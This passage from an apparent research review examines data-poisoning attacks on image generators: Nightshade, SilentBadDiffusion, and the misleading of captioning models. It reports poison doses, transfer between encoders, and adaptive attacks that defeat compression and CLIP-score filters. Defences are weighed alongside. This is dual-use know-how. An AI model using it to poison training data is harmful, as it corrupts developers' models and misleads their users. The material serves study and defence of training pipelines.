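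These thresholds are for names that have few other pictures to compete with. They suggest that an attacker could give an obscure name a meaning with a few hundred pictures, even in a web-scale model. To change the meaning of "dragon", the attacker's pictures must also outweigh the real pictures of dragons. It would fit the results so far if the number of poisoned pictures needed had two parts, a minimum of perhaps a hundred or more for the model to learn anything and an amount that grows with the number of clean pictures of the same concept. The minimum might be a large part of the total for "alien" but would hardly matter for "portrait".

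Tests of SilentBadDiffusion, a copyright attack on image generators, suggest that unrelated clean pictures weaken a poison too. Wang and colleagues tested their attack once with a fixed number of poisoned pictures and once with a fixed number of clean ones. The two tests let readers compare runs with similar shares of poison but different numbers of poisoned pictures.

| Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures | Poison's share | Copies of the target picture |
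|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

The success rate closely follows the poisoned share of the training data. The attack did only slightly better with 118 poisoned pictures among 30,000 clean ones than with 36 among 10,000, despite using more than three times as many poisoned pictures. Every model made 100 passes over its data, so it was trained on each poisoned picture 100 times regardless of how much clean data it received.

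This is stronger evidence about image generators than the language-model result, but it comes from a different attack. SilentBadDiffusion has to make a model memorise several objects in detail and then combine them, which may be easier to disrupt than a general shift from dogs to cats. In all the runs, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was also fine-tuned on at most 60,000 clean pictures.

If the poisoned share of the training data matters in the same way for Nightshade, the hundred poisoned pairs needed per concept would grow with the size of an update. In an update of 10 million pairs, a hundred times larger than the one Shan and colleagues describe in their main text, the same share would mean about 10,000 poisoned pairs per concept. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, a hundred would still be enough. To settle the question for web-scale training, researchers would have to train several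 generators from scratch with the same poisoned pairs and different amounts of clean data. Verma and colleagues estimate that a comparable series of models, for a single concept with 100,000 pictures, would cost about $10 million.

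## Do poisons made for one model work on another?

The doses estimated so far assume that the attacker computed the perturbation with the image encoder of the model that later trains on the picture. An artist can rarely do this, because Nightshade computes the perturbation for one particular encoder, and the picture may be used to train a different model, perhaps one that nobody has built yet. If the poison doesn't work on that model, the picture of a dog is a useful training example with an accurate caption.

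Shan and colleagues found that poisons succeeded 72% to 90% of the time when the attacker and developer used different models. But in 2025, researchers from the same laboratory wrote that such poisons probably have little effect on other models. Much of the difference is due to how similar the models' encoders are.

### What two encoders need to have in common

Write F for the encoder the attacker used and G for the encoder of the model that trains on the picture. As before, x is the dog picture, xᵃ the generated cat and δ the perturbation. The attacker's search brings F(x + δ) close to F(xᵃ). For the poison to work on the other model, this has to hold too:

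‖G(x + δ) − G(xᵃ)‖ is much smaller than ‖G(x) − G(xᵃ)‖

A poison made for one model works on another if the pixel changes that make a dog resemble a cat in the attacker's encoder also do so in the developer's, even if the two encoders produce different numbers. This is automatic when the developer has reused the attacker's encoder, which is common. Separately trained encoders may also respond alike, because they have similar designs and learned to compress similar photographs.

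A perturbation exploits an encoder's oversensitivity to certain faint patterns, and retraining can remove that oversensitivity. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) retrained an encoder to respond more smoothly to small changes, which made it resist both Mist and Glaze. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder for about an hour on some 2,000 noisy pictures. The test pictures carried PhotoGuard, a protection that moves a picture's features towards those of another picture, as Nightshade does. Edits of these pictures had an FID (a measure of how much two sets of images differ) of 69.9 compared with edits of clean ones. Passing the pictures through the retrained encoder before editing lowered this to 33.7, close to the 26.7 for unprotected pictures treated the same way. Both projects trained their encoders to ignore small disturbances,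 so ordinary retraining would probably weaken a poison less.

Newer encoders don't seem to be less sensitive overall. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates an upper limit on how much each of five encoders can magnify a small change in the picture. For the main part of the output, the limits ranged from 0.63 to 0.88, with 0.67 for the first Stable Diffusion encoder and 0.63 for that of Stable Diffusion 3. The absolute values are doubtful, since other researchers have measured changes up to ten times as large in the features as in the pixels. But the similarity between encoders still suggests that a perturbation fails on a new encoder because it pushes the features in the wrong direction.

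### Nightshade's own transfer test

Shan and colleagues made 200 poisoned pairs per concept with each of their four models, then trained every model on every set.

| Model used to make the poison | Small model trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 81% | 86% |
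| SDXL | 90% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The attack succeeded 87% to 96% of the time on the model the poison was made for and 72% to 90% of the time on other models. Clean models score no more than 8% on this measure, so the poison carried over even where the success rate was lowest.

Poisons made with SDXL transferred best, averaging 89% on the other three models, against 85% for those made with Stable Diffusion 2, 83% for DeepFloyd and 76% for the small model. Shan and colleagues attribute this to SDXL being the strongest of the four, with image features that generalise better. The small model's poor result fits that explanation, because it was trained on only a million pairs. However, the attacker's model also draws the anchor images, so SDXL may have done better because it drew more typical cats. Four models are too few to separate these explanations.

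The test probably understates how much a mismatch weakens the poison, because 200 pairs is more than a matched attack needs. With matching models, 50 pairs were enough for a success rate of 70% to 80%. On SDXL, 200 pairs from the small model therefore did about as much damage as 50 matched pairs, so they had lost roughly three-quarters of their strength. Poisons made with SDXL lost much less. Repeating the test with 50 pairs would show the differences more clearly.

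#### The puzzle of DeepFloyd

The results for DeepFloyd are hard to explain, because it works directly on pixels and has no VAE for the poison to act on. Its first stage also generates images at only 64 by 64 pixels, so a 512-pixel photograph shrinks eightfold on each side before that stage trains on it.

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, computed perturbations directly against several models and measured how badly each model then edited the pictures. The faintest perturbations raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID by 68, and the strongest by 181. Perturbations made for the two DeepFloyd stages they tested changed FID by at most three points in either direction. Nightshade, by contrast, reportedly corrupted DeepFloyd at least 79% of the time with poisons made for other models.

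Xue and Chen edited single pictures with a finished model, whereas Shan and colleagues trained on 200 pictures per concept. That difference could matter, because training on many pictures lets a small, consistent bias build up. But a faintly altered picture of a dog has almost the same pixels as the original, so it is unclear how such pictures could teach a model that works on pixels to draw anything other than a dog. The DeepFloyd figures therefore deserve less weight than the others until someone replicates them.

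Xue and Chen also attacked DiT, which uses an image encoder but has a transformer in place of the U-Net, Stable Diffusion's older network design. DiT's FID rose by 36 to 89, so switching to a transformer doesn't in itself make a model safe. Xue and Chen blame the encoder for the weakness. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) supports this with a test that skipped the encoder and altered the features directly. The denoising network still predicted the noise sensibly, although the changes were nearly ten times as large as those usually allowed in pixels. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) instead calls the denoising process the most vulnerable part. Either way, the encoder matters most for Nightshade, because its search uses only the encoder.

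### The laboratory's later view

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) described an attack on captioners in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, which shares four authors with *Nightshade*. To explain why a new attack is useful, they write that clean-label poisons require knowledge of the trained model's feature space, and that those computed for one model "are likely to have low impact on other models".

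They present no experiment with this remark, and it helps the case for their new attack, which doesn't depend on the generator's encoder. The 2023 table is a measurement, so it is better evidence for the models it covers. But those models date from 2023 or earlier, and two of the four belong to the Stable Diffusion family. The later remark is the more plausible forecast for the wider range of encoders now in use. The high dose also helps reconcile the two, since a poison that has lost most of its strength can still score above 70% if the model is trained on 200 examples of it.

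Wu and colleagues corrupted FLUX, a newer generator, with a success rate of at least 94%. They used pictures with false captions, which don't have to fool an image encoder. FLUX evidently learns a wrong association easily when the picture's features really are those of the wrong object. Nobody has shown that a Nightshade perturbation can produce such features for FLUX.

### The encoders in newer generators

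Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2 encode each 8-by-8 block of pixels as four numbers. Later encoders keep much more detail. According to *FLUX.2*, a set of notes on that model's technical report, FLUX.1 uses four times as many numbers per block as the original Stable Diffusion encoder, and FLUX.2 uses eight times as many. Stable Diffusion 3 uses the same number as FLUX.1.

| Encoder | Numbers per block | Features of a 512 by 512 picture | Pixel values per feature |
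|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2 | 4 | 16,384 | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | 16 | 65,536 | 12 |
| FLUX.2 | 32 | 131,072 | 6 |

Nightshade relies on images having many more pixel values than the encoder has features, as the right-hand column shows. FLUX.2 has only six pixel values per feature instead of 48, which leaves much less room to search for a subtle change, so even a poison made for FLUX.2 might have to be more visible to have the same effect. The developers also trained the FLUX.2 encoder to align with DINOv2, a network that recognises what pictures contain. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes it harder to get the encoder to represent a picture of a dog as a cat.

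Toolmakers can at least target many of the newer encoders directly, because they are public. *BlurGuard* computed protections directly against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* adapted three older protections to Step1X-Edit, a transformer-based image editor, and the protections badly distorted its edits. A single encoder can also serve several generators. Black Forest Labs (2025), the company behind FLUX, describes its new VAE as the foundation for every FLUX.2 model, and Microsoft's Lens model uses it too, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. A poison that worked on this encoder could therefore affect models from more than one company.

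Other generators either have no image encoder for an attacker to target or don't make its details public. HiDream-O1-Image, like DeepFloyd, works on pixels. GPT-4o generates pictures autoregressively, predicting them piece by piece much as a language model predicts words, but OpenAI has not published the details of how it converts pictures into those pieces. Midjourney doesn't disclose its encoder either.

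No published study appears to have trained Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or an autoregressive generator on images poisoned with Nightshade and counted how often the model then failed. The closest evidence comes from tools that protect individual images against editing or imitation.

### How well protection tools transfer

Protections made for one version of Stable Diffusion usually work on others. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found little loss of effectiveness between versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, PhotoGuard perturbations made for version 1.5 disrupted version 2.0 (FID 67.5) almost as much as version 1.5 (FID 69.9). However, *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* found that perturbations made on version 1 transferred well to version 2, but not the other way round.

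Qiu and colleagues tested the case most like poisoning, in which someone fine-tunes a model on protected pictures. They used version 1.5 to protect the pictures with ACE, a method designed against fine-tuning. The pictures generated after fine-tuning had an FID of 220 on that model, 203 on version 2.1 and 215 on DreamShaper, a community variant. The FID was lower, at 139, on LCM, a version altered to generate pictures in fewer steps.

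Transfer to FLUX was much weaker. The next table gives the FID of edited pictures, where a higher value means more disruption. All the protections were made using Stable Diffusion 1.5. The editing methods differ between columns, so only large gaps in FID mean much.

| Protection | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX.1 Kontext | FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 8 | 11 |
| ACE | 25 | 12 | 7 |
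| Smooth | 121 | 28 | 20 |
| VOID | 299 | 105 | 87 |

ACE's low scores are uninformative about transfer, because ACE does little against editing even on the model it was made for. Smooth, which targets editing, lost most of its effect and did only somewhat better than random noise. VOID, which Qiu and colleagues propose, kept about a third of its score.

VOID's partial success may not carry over to Nightshade. VOID corrupts the generated picture by making the encoder's output more random, rather than by steering the features towards another object. On FLUX it produced strange colours and distorted shapes. A protection can spoil the picture in any way, but Nightshade's images must all shift what the model associates with a word in the same direction. If another encoder scatters those shifts, they will partly cancel out.

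Commercial editors seem largely unaffected by protections made for Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* reports that Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini all edited protected pictures about as well as clean ones, but it gives only example pictures, not scores. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* reports some damage to faces and artistic structure in an early test of transfer from version 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3, but describes the results as inconclusive.

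A recent protection method also relied on a shared component to work across models. Many new image editors process a picture with both a VAE and a vision-language model, which also interprets the user's instruction. In *DiE-VL*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations using only the vision-language model and tested the same 100 protected pictures on two editors. Compared with the best earlier protection, their method reduced how well the editors followed instructions by 81% on Step1X-Edit and 72% on Qwen-Image-Edit. The method requires the editors to use the same vision-language model, so these results don't show that a perturbation would work on an unrelated one.

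These studies mostly test the editing of one picture at a time. Training combines many pictures, so a poison that transfers weakly might still work if more poisoned pictures are included.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

A poisoned picture usually changes before it reaches the model, even when nobody is trying to remove the poison. Websites compress uploads, and developers crop and resize pictures to fit their training format. A developer who trains at 512 by 512 pixels would shrink a 2,048-by-2,048 illustration fourfold on each side. Each new pixel then averages a block of 16 old ones, so fine changes in opposite directions cancel out. Cropping can also shift the picture against the encoder's 8-by-8 blocks, so that the poison pattern no longer lines up with them as it did when it was computed.

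*Nightshade Data Poisoning*, an article by the security company Mindgard, says that Nightshade's changes survive resizing, cropping, compression and even photographing the screen. The University of Chicago's user guide is more cautious, advising artists to resize a picture before applying Nightshade for the greatest effect, though it allows them to save the result as a JPEG. Artists can't control what a website or developer does to the picture later.

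Martin and colleagues report that Glaze, a related tool, keeps some of its effect after compression and moderate rescaling. Xue and Chen found that strong perturbations from PhotoGuard, another related tool, raised the FID of edited pictures from 166 to 375. JPEG compression lowered it only to 359, but cropping and resizing lowered it to 295, removing nearly two-fifths of the increase.

Compression had a larger effect in tests that involved training. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw particular subjects and checked how many generated pictures showed the right kind of object. After training on clean pictures, 59% did. PhotoGuard reduced this to 24%, and compression raised it to 43%. With Mist, compression raised it from 35% to 48%. Both gains were just over half of the loss. In a separate test of style imitation with fainter perturbations, compression recovered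 nearly all of the loss. Pictures generated from Mist-protected art matched the artist's genre 1% of the time without compression and 90% with it.

Blurring affects fine detail much as shrinking does, and it may weaken a poison even more. Qiu and colleagues report that blurring cut ACE's FID in fine-tuning from 220 to 73, while JPEG compression cut it to 135. Their table warrants some caution because all six scores for older tools after added noise are exactly 10 points below the untreated scores.

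Nightshade could do better or worse than these tools. Its changes are fainter than the PhotoGuard perturbations in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, so a smaller loss could make them useless. But it puts a larger share of its changes than Glaze does into broad areas of light and shade, which survive shrinking better than fine texture.

Losses from an unfamiliar encoder and from preprocessing also compound. If a different encoder reduces the poison to a quarter of its strength, and resizing halves what is left, artists need about eight times as many pictures to do the same damage. A toolmaker can limit the loss from preprocessing by repeatedly compressing and resizing the picture while searching for changes, and keeping only those that still work. Zhao and colleagues did this, and their pictures still resisted editing better than the alternatives after compression and resizing. Nightshade can make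 only a small visible change to each picture, and a version built this way would have to use some of that change for durability, leaving less for moving the dog towards the cat.

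## What happens when the trainer rewrites the captions

Developers often replace captions as well as resizing or compressing pictures. Using a captioning model to write new captions removes an attacker's false ones but leaves any perturbation in the picture. It also gives attackers a new target, because the captioning model is a neural network too, and a perturbation can mislead it.

### Why developers replace alt text

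Alt text usually names the main subject and little else. Raters in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) scored captions for how faithful and complete they were, giving alt text an average of 2.9, short machine-written captions 3.58 and long ones 4.3. The paper suggests two reasons why machine-written captions improve an image generator: they resemble the prompts people type, and they give the model more information about each picture.

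Rewriting captions became popular with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed image generators' trouble with detailed prompts on inaccurate web captions, and trained a captioning model to write new ones.

Wu and colleagues at the University of Chicago, whose attack on captioners also corrupted FLUX, checked the documentation of 13 image generators released between 2022 and October 2024. They found nothing concrete about the captions for three of them (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX). Eight of the other ten were released since DALL-E 3, and the developers of all eight used machine-written captions. OpenAI and Google used in-house captioners, while the other six developers used captioners that anyone can download. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, calls machine captioning an industry standard.

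Price helps explain why public captioners are so common. *GPIC* (2026) used a public model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, to caption its collection of 100 million pictures, which took about 1,500 hours of computing on H100 graphics cards. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $3,000. The same job would cost $60,000 at Microsoft's price of $0.60 per thousand captions, or $150,000 at Google's price of $1.50. But an attacker can also download the public captioner and study it.

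### One bird, two kinds of poison

Suppose again that an attacker wants a model to draw chandeliers when someone asks for a bird. In the dirty-label version, the attacker posts a photograph of a chandelier with the alt text "a bird on a frosty branch". The captioner receives only the photograph and writes "a brass chandelier in a hallway". The developer trains on the photograph with the new caption, so the attacker has only supplied a correctly labelled chandelier.

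In the clean-label version, the perturbed photograph shows a bird. The perturbation has little effect on the captioner, whose encoder differs from the generator's, so the captioner writes "a small bird perched on a branch". That caption is true, but it still pairs the word "bird" with the chandelier-like features that the generator's encoder produces. The attacker loses only control over the caption, though a long machine-written one that also describes the frost, the branch and the light might dilute the effect.

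Shan and colleagues tested this on Nightshade by discarding all the captions in a poisoned dataset and having a captioning model, BLIP, write new ones. BLIP often still named the poisoned concept or a related one, and the attack success rate fell by less than six percentage points for both the small model trained from scratch and SDXL. However, the test used 300 poisoned pairs per concept, and a dose that high can hide a large drop in the attack's strength, as in the transfer test. The result shows that the attack survived new captions but gives little indication of how much they weakened it.

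Shan and colleagues expected this result because most captioners are built on models that match pictures with texts. These models respond to what a picture shows overall, whereas a generator's encoder has to preserve fine detail. The researchers add that a better captioner might change the outcome. Captioning the poisoned bird "a chandelier" would make it harmless, since the caption would roughly match the features the model receives. But a captioner could only write that if the perturbation affected it in the same way as the generator's encoder.

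#### Logos and copied pictures

New captions could also weaken the hidden advertising that Jang and colleagues tested. The model learned to add their logo to its pictures in general, partly because no caption mentioned it. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a captioner instructed to mention any visible text or watermark. If it writes "a mug with a yellow fox logo", the generator can learn to connect the logo with those words and leave it out of other pictures. The captioner in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) records watermarks separately, in structured notes written alongside the caption.

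The Pepsi attack by Chang and colleagues looks even more fragile. They took captions written by a captioner and shortened "pepsi cola" to "cola", so a developer's captioner would probably put the brand name back. A new company's emblem on a dog's collar would be harder to counter this way, because a short caption may well omit the emblem.

For the copyright attack, a captioner would replace the phrase "crooked red lighthouse" with its own words, perhaps different ones for each picture. This might weaken the association between the phrase and the lighthouse, but it wouldn't correct any errors, because the original captions were accurate.

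### Web text that still gets through

A developer who uses machine-written captions may keep some of the originals. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, describes a mix of half original and half machine-written captions. A captioning model can name only concepts it has learned, and a generator trained entirely on its captions might forget others. Compared with original captions alone, the mix raised the overall score on a test of prompt following from 43% to 50%. OpenAI kept about 5% of the original captions for DALL-E 3. *Z-Image* reports using the original text "with a small probability", and *Wan-Image* (2026) lists alt text, page titles, user tags and passages from the surrounding article among its training captions.

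Dirty-label poison can therefore survive, but in smaller amounts. If half of the false captions remain, the attacker needs roughly twice as many pictures, and if only 5% remain, the attacker needs about twenty times as many. The new captions also turn the rest of the attacker's pictures into correct examples of the destination concept.

Web text can influence the machine-written captions too. Z-Image's captioner receives information that came with the picture, which helps it name landmarks such as West Lake in Hangzhou. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "knowledge captions" that add background information about the image. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), which isn't about image generators, prints an instruction that gives the captioner the page's title and alt text as a guide and tells it to use any brand name in the alt text.

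Such a captioner is unlikely to call a chandelier a bird, but it might accept a false name for a building, a breed of dog or an unfamiliar brand. The training pipelines for Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 also discard pairs whose text matches the picture poorly. This filtering should remove a chandelier labelled as a bird, but probably not a spaniel labelled as a setter.

### Making the captioner write the false caption

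Wu and colleagues found a way to make dirty-label poisoning work even when a captioner rewrites the captions. Their attack starts with a picture of the destination concept, rather than the poisoned concept as in Nightshade. The attacker posts a photograph that people recognise as a chandelier, with a perturbation that leads the captioner to describe a bird. The developer then trains on real chandelier features with a caption about a bird, which the attacker didn't have to supply.

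The experiments covered three public captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. CogVLM wrote the machine-made captions for Stable Diffusion 3, so the choice was realistic for 2024. The experiments used 25 pairs of common concepts. A caption counted as false only if it named the poisoned concept, did not name the destination concept, and matched a picture of the poisoned concept better than it matched the original picture.

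The attack produced a false caption an average of 72% of the time on pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 91% of the time on Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection with many detailed photographs. Success rates differed between captioners by no more than four percentage points on either collection. Wu and colleagues suspect that detailed pictures leave more room to hide a perturbation, while many LAION pictures show one object on a plain background.

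The false captions were of normal length and usually close to the ones the attacker wanted. Asking the captioner for more or less detail made almost no difference. *i1* (2026) recommends writing several captions for each picture because they improve the generator. This probably wouldn't prevent the attack if one captioner writes them all, because a captioner that mistakes a chandelier for a bird could repeat the mistake in each caption. Captioners remain vulnerable, and *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports success rates of 94% to 96% in making them write captions of the attacker's choice.

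#### What the generators learned

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned three pretrained generators on 12,500 image-caption pairs, with 125 poisoned pairs for each of 25 concepts. For comparison, they also used unperturbed pictures of the same kinds with captions changed by hand. These results are for Photo-Concept-Bucket with CogVLM as the captioner.

| Generator | Attack success, captioner misled | Attack success, captions changed by hand |
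|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 9% on the same measure. The perturbed pictures damaged that model more than the hand-labelled ones did, and this also held for the other captioners and for LAION-Aesthetics. Wu and colleagues think the perturbation makes the generator's predictions worse during training, which leads to larger corrections. On SDXL and FLUX the two methods performed almost equally. Each figure comes from about 250 generated pictures, so a difference of one point is two or three pictures.

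They varied the dose on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The right-hand column assumes that the whole training set stayed at 12,500 pairs.

| Poisoned pairs per concept | Attack success rate | Poison's share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0% |
| 25 | 58% | 5% |
| 50 | 82% | 10% |
| 75 | 87% | 15% |
| 100 | 89% | 20% |
| 125 | 95% | 25% |

Twenty-five pictures is very few, but the update was small too. At the highest dose, 3,125 of the 12,500 pairs were poisoned. A subject that appeared in one of every hundred clean pictures would have had only about 94 clean pairs against 125 poisoned ones. Poisoning 25 concepts together may also have damaged the model in general, which would raise the success rate for each of them. However, Wu and colleagues report that the generated pictures often showed the destination concept clearly.

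These doses are close to those of the plain mislabelling attack in *Nightshade*, which needed poison amounting to 0.75% to 1% of the update for each concept to reach success rates of 85% to just over 90%. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 100 pairs (0.8% of the update) gave a success rate of 89%, and 125 pairs (1%) gave 95%. Misleading the captioner seems to restore dirty-label poison to about its old strength, and the number of poison pairs is small mostly because the update was smaller.

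They also trained a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. With 500 poisoned pairs per concept, which together made up 2.5% of the data, the attack success rate was 97%. This is better evidence about a new model than the fine-tuning tests, but it is a single run on a collection about 200 times smaller than MONET.

All these tests used only poisoned pictures that had already misled the captioner. An attacker posting pictures on the web would need extra ones to make up for failures. At LLaVA's 73% success rate on LAION-Aesthetics, getting 500 false captions would take about 685 pictures, and a crawler would have to collect all of them. The failures would reach the generator as chandelier pictures with correct captions.

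### Captioners that the attacker cannot inspect

The basic attack rarely works on captioners other than the one it was made for. Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the pictures got a false caption from other captioners. Nightshade transferred much better between image generators in its creators' tests. An attacker who targets the captioner doesn't have to guess the generator's image encoder, but does have to guess which captioner a developer will choose, possibly years in advance.

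The captioner is easier to guess when developers choose the same one. GPIC's captions came from one version of Qwen3-VL, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* mentions a larger version in the pipeline for the generator JoyAI-Image. A perturbation that misled a popular captioner could affect every generator whose developer used that captioner. But developers soon switch to newer captioners. A picture made to mislead CogVLM in 2024 would probably get an accurate caption from Qwen3-VL in 2026, and would then be an ordinary training example.

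Wu and colleagues also built a version of the attack for unfamiliar captioners. It produced false captions 73% of the time with LLaVA and 81% with BLIP-3, but only 19% with CogVLM, whose image encoder is newer and less like the ones they used to prepare the attack. They then tested the images on two commercial services.

| Service | Pictures given a false caption | Attack success after training only on those pictures |
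|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% | 82% |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% | 73% |

The 82% and 73% in the right-hand column cover only pictures that had already misled the captioning service. Wu and colleagues gathered 125 of these per concept and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. More than half of the poisoned pictures failed to mislead the service, so the percentages overstate the chance that a poisoned picture gets past a commercial captioner and corrupts a generator. The tests also used only the four pairs of concepts that had been easiest to mislabel in earlier experiments, so the attack would probably work less well on a typical concept.

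An attacker could still select the pictures in advance, since both services are open to the public and checking several hundred pictures costs a few dollars. The attacker could then post only the ones that work. This helps only if the developer uses the same service. Google used an in-house captioner for its Imagen 3 generator, and the test on Vertex AI doesn't show whether that captioner has the same weakness.

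Wu and colleagues reported the problem to researchers at Microsoft and Google and sent sample pictures. Microsoft replied that it saw no security impact. Wu and colleagues mention no such assessment from Google. Microsoft's answer is reasonable if the concern is that someone could break into its service or steal data from it. A developer who pays for captions and trains a generator on them has a different concern, because false captions damage the generator.

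### Protecting the captioner

A developer can give the captioner an altered copy of each picture and train the generator on the original. Compressing only the copy keeps detail that the generator would lose if its training pictures were compressed. Wu and colleagues tested three such alterations, using CogVLM and the same four pairs of concepts. They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence in detail.

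| Treatment before captioning | Basic attack: false captions | Basic attack: success on the generator | Adaptive attack: false captions | Adaptive attack: success on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

Compression stopped the basic attack completely, leaving its success rate no higher than the 9% that a clean generator scores. The adaptive attack restored most of the effect. The success rates broadly follow the number of false captions that remain. For example, with added noise, about 33 of 125 pictures would have kept a false caption, and the basic attack did as well as it had with 25 pictures in the dose test.

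A developer can also check each finished caption against its picture. When set to discard 5% of clean pairs, a filter based on the CLIP score removed every poisoned pair from the basic attack but only 6% from the adaptive one. At the same false positive rate, a filter for high training loss caught 45% of the basic attack's pairs, one for poor picture quality caught 6%, and one for badly written captions caught 1%.

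A developer can't rely on keeping the defence secret, even though it is generous to assume that the attacker knows which one is used and how it is set up. The version made for unfamiliar captioners was not designed to beat any of these defences, yet it produced false captions 70% to 83% of the time after compression, blurring or added noise. The CLIP filter removed only 13% of its pairs.

#### Asking several captioners

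Nvidia's developers used several captioners for SANA and chose one caption for each picture, favouring those with higher CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues did the same with three captioners. When they always took the caption with the highest score, the adaptive attack produced a false caption 99% of the time and corrupted the generator 84% of the time. When they chose more randomly, the rates fell to 38% and 60%. The 38% is about what one would expect if the attack misled one of the three captioners and the developer picked among them at random.

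Discarding pictures on which the captioners disagree might work better than choosing between their captions. The basic attack almost never misled a second captioner, so this rule should catch nearly all of it, but the trainer would have to run more captioners and would lose some clean pictures that they describe differently. The version of the attack built for unfamiliar captioners would be harder to catch, because it often misled both LLaVA and BLIP-3.

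*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline with cross-checks of this kind. One program reads any text in the picture, another identifies real-world entities, and a further step compares the entities with the caption. The check is meant to keep captions factually accurate, but it could also expose a false caption unless the programs all share the captioner's weakness.

#### Cleaning every picture first

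The most effective defence, cleaning the pictures with the diffusion-based tool DiffPure, was also the slowest. Wu and colleagues found that it cut the adaptive attack's false captions to 1.7%. But cleaning 50,000 pictures would take more than 26 days on a single TITAN RTX graphics card, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, 100 million pictures would take 1.25 million hours, compared with 1,500 hours for captioning GPIC. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the captioning ran on H100s, which are much faster cards.

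Cleaning also made the captions worse. The average CLIP score between the original pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the pairs fell below 0.2, a common cutoff for discarding them. Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clean pictures captioned in this way, and when prompted for two small birds on rocks by the sea, it produced a picture with no birds. They used a cleaner trained on ImageNet with its standard settings, so a newer or better-adjusted one might do less harm.

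### What an artist would gain

Wu and colleagues see the attack as another deterrent against training without permission. They have published the code for their basic attacks on the three public captioners, and in 2025 they were developing a separate tool for artists called Hemlock. Compression defeated the published attacks in their tests, so a website's routine compression might disable the perturbation before a developer collects the picture.

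Such a tool would also protect artists differently from Nightshade. An illustrator who uses Nightshade on pictures of dragons damages what a model draws for "dragon". If the same pictures led a captioner to write "cat", they would damage what the model draws for "cat" instead. This would give the illustrator some protection, because the model would learn nothing about dragons from the pictures. But the model would still train on the artwork's real features, so a user who asks for a cat might get something that looks like one of the illustrator's dragons.

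## Can curators find the poisons by checking captions and whole datasets?

A curator can try to find the poisoned image-caption pairs and remove them. Shan and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on Nightshade. Every filter that checked pairs individually missed more than half of the poison while discarding a tenth of the clean data. *TraceGuard*, published in September 2026, presents a filter of the same name that looks for patterns across a whole dataset. The filter removed 98.4% of the poison in tests, but none of those tests involved an image generator.

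### Checking one pair at a time

Shan and colleagues assumed that the developer knows how Nightshade works and has the model the attacker used to make the poison. They set each filter to flag 10% of clean pairs and measured how much of the poison it found.

| What the filter looks for | Kind of poison | Share of poison found | Fall in attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | Nightshade | 47% | Under 5% |
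| Poor match between caption and picture | Nightshade | 47% | Under 4% |
| Poor match between caption and picture | Dirty-label | 89% | – |
| Unusual gradient | Nightshade | Under 32% | – |

A developer can run the dataset through a clean model and discard the pairs with the highest training loss, which is the model's error in predicting the noise in a picture. Poisoned pairs should have high loss, but many ordinary web pairs also have high loss, for instance because the caption has little to do with the picture. Shan and colleagues add that some high-loss pairs are correct examples of unusual things, and that a model draws those things worse without these examples.

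Whether a caption matches its picture is easier to check, because curators already calculate CLIP scores. Filtering by these scores works well on a picture of a chandelier captioned as a bird, but poorly on Nightshade, whose perturbation has little effect on CLIP. CLIP still matches the altered bird with the word "bird". Shan and colleagues suggest that a developer could build a matching model that responds to the perturbation as the generator does, but they did not test one. An attacker can also optimise pictures to pass a CLIP filter, as Wu and colleagues did when they misled captioners.

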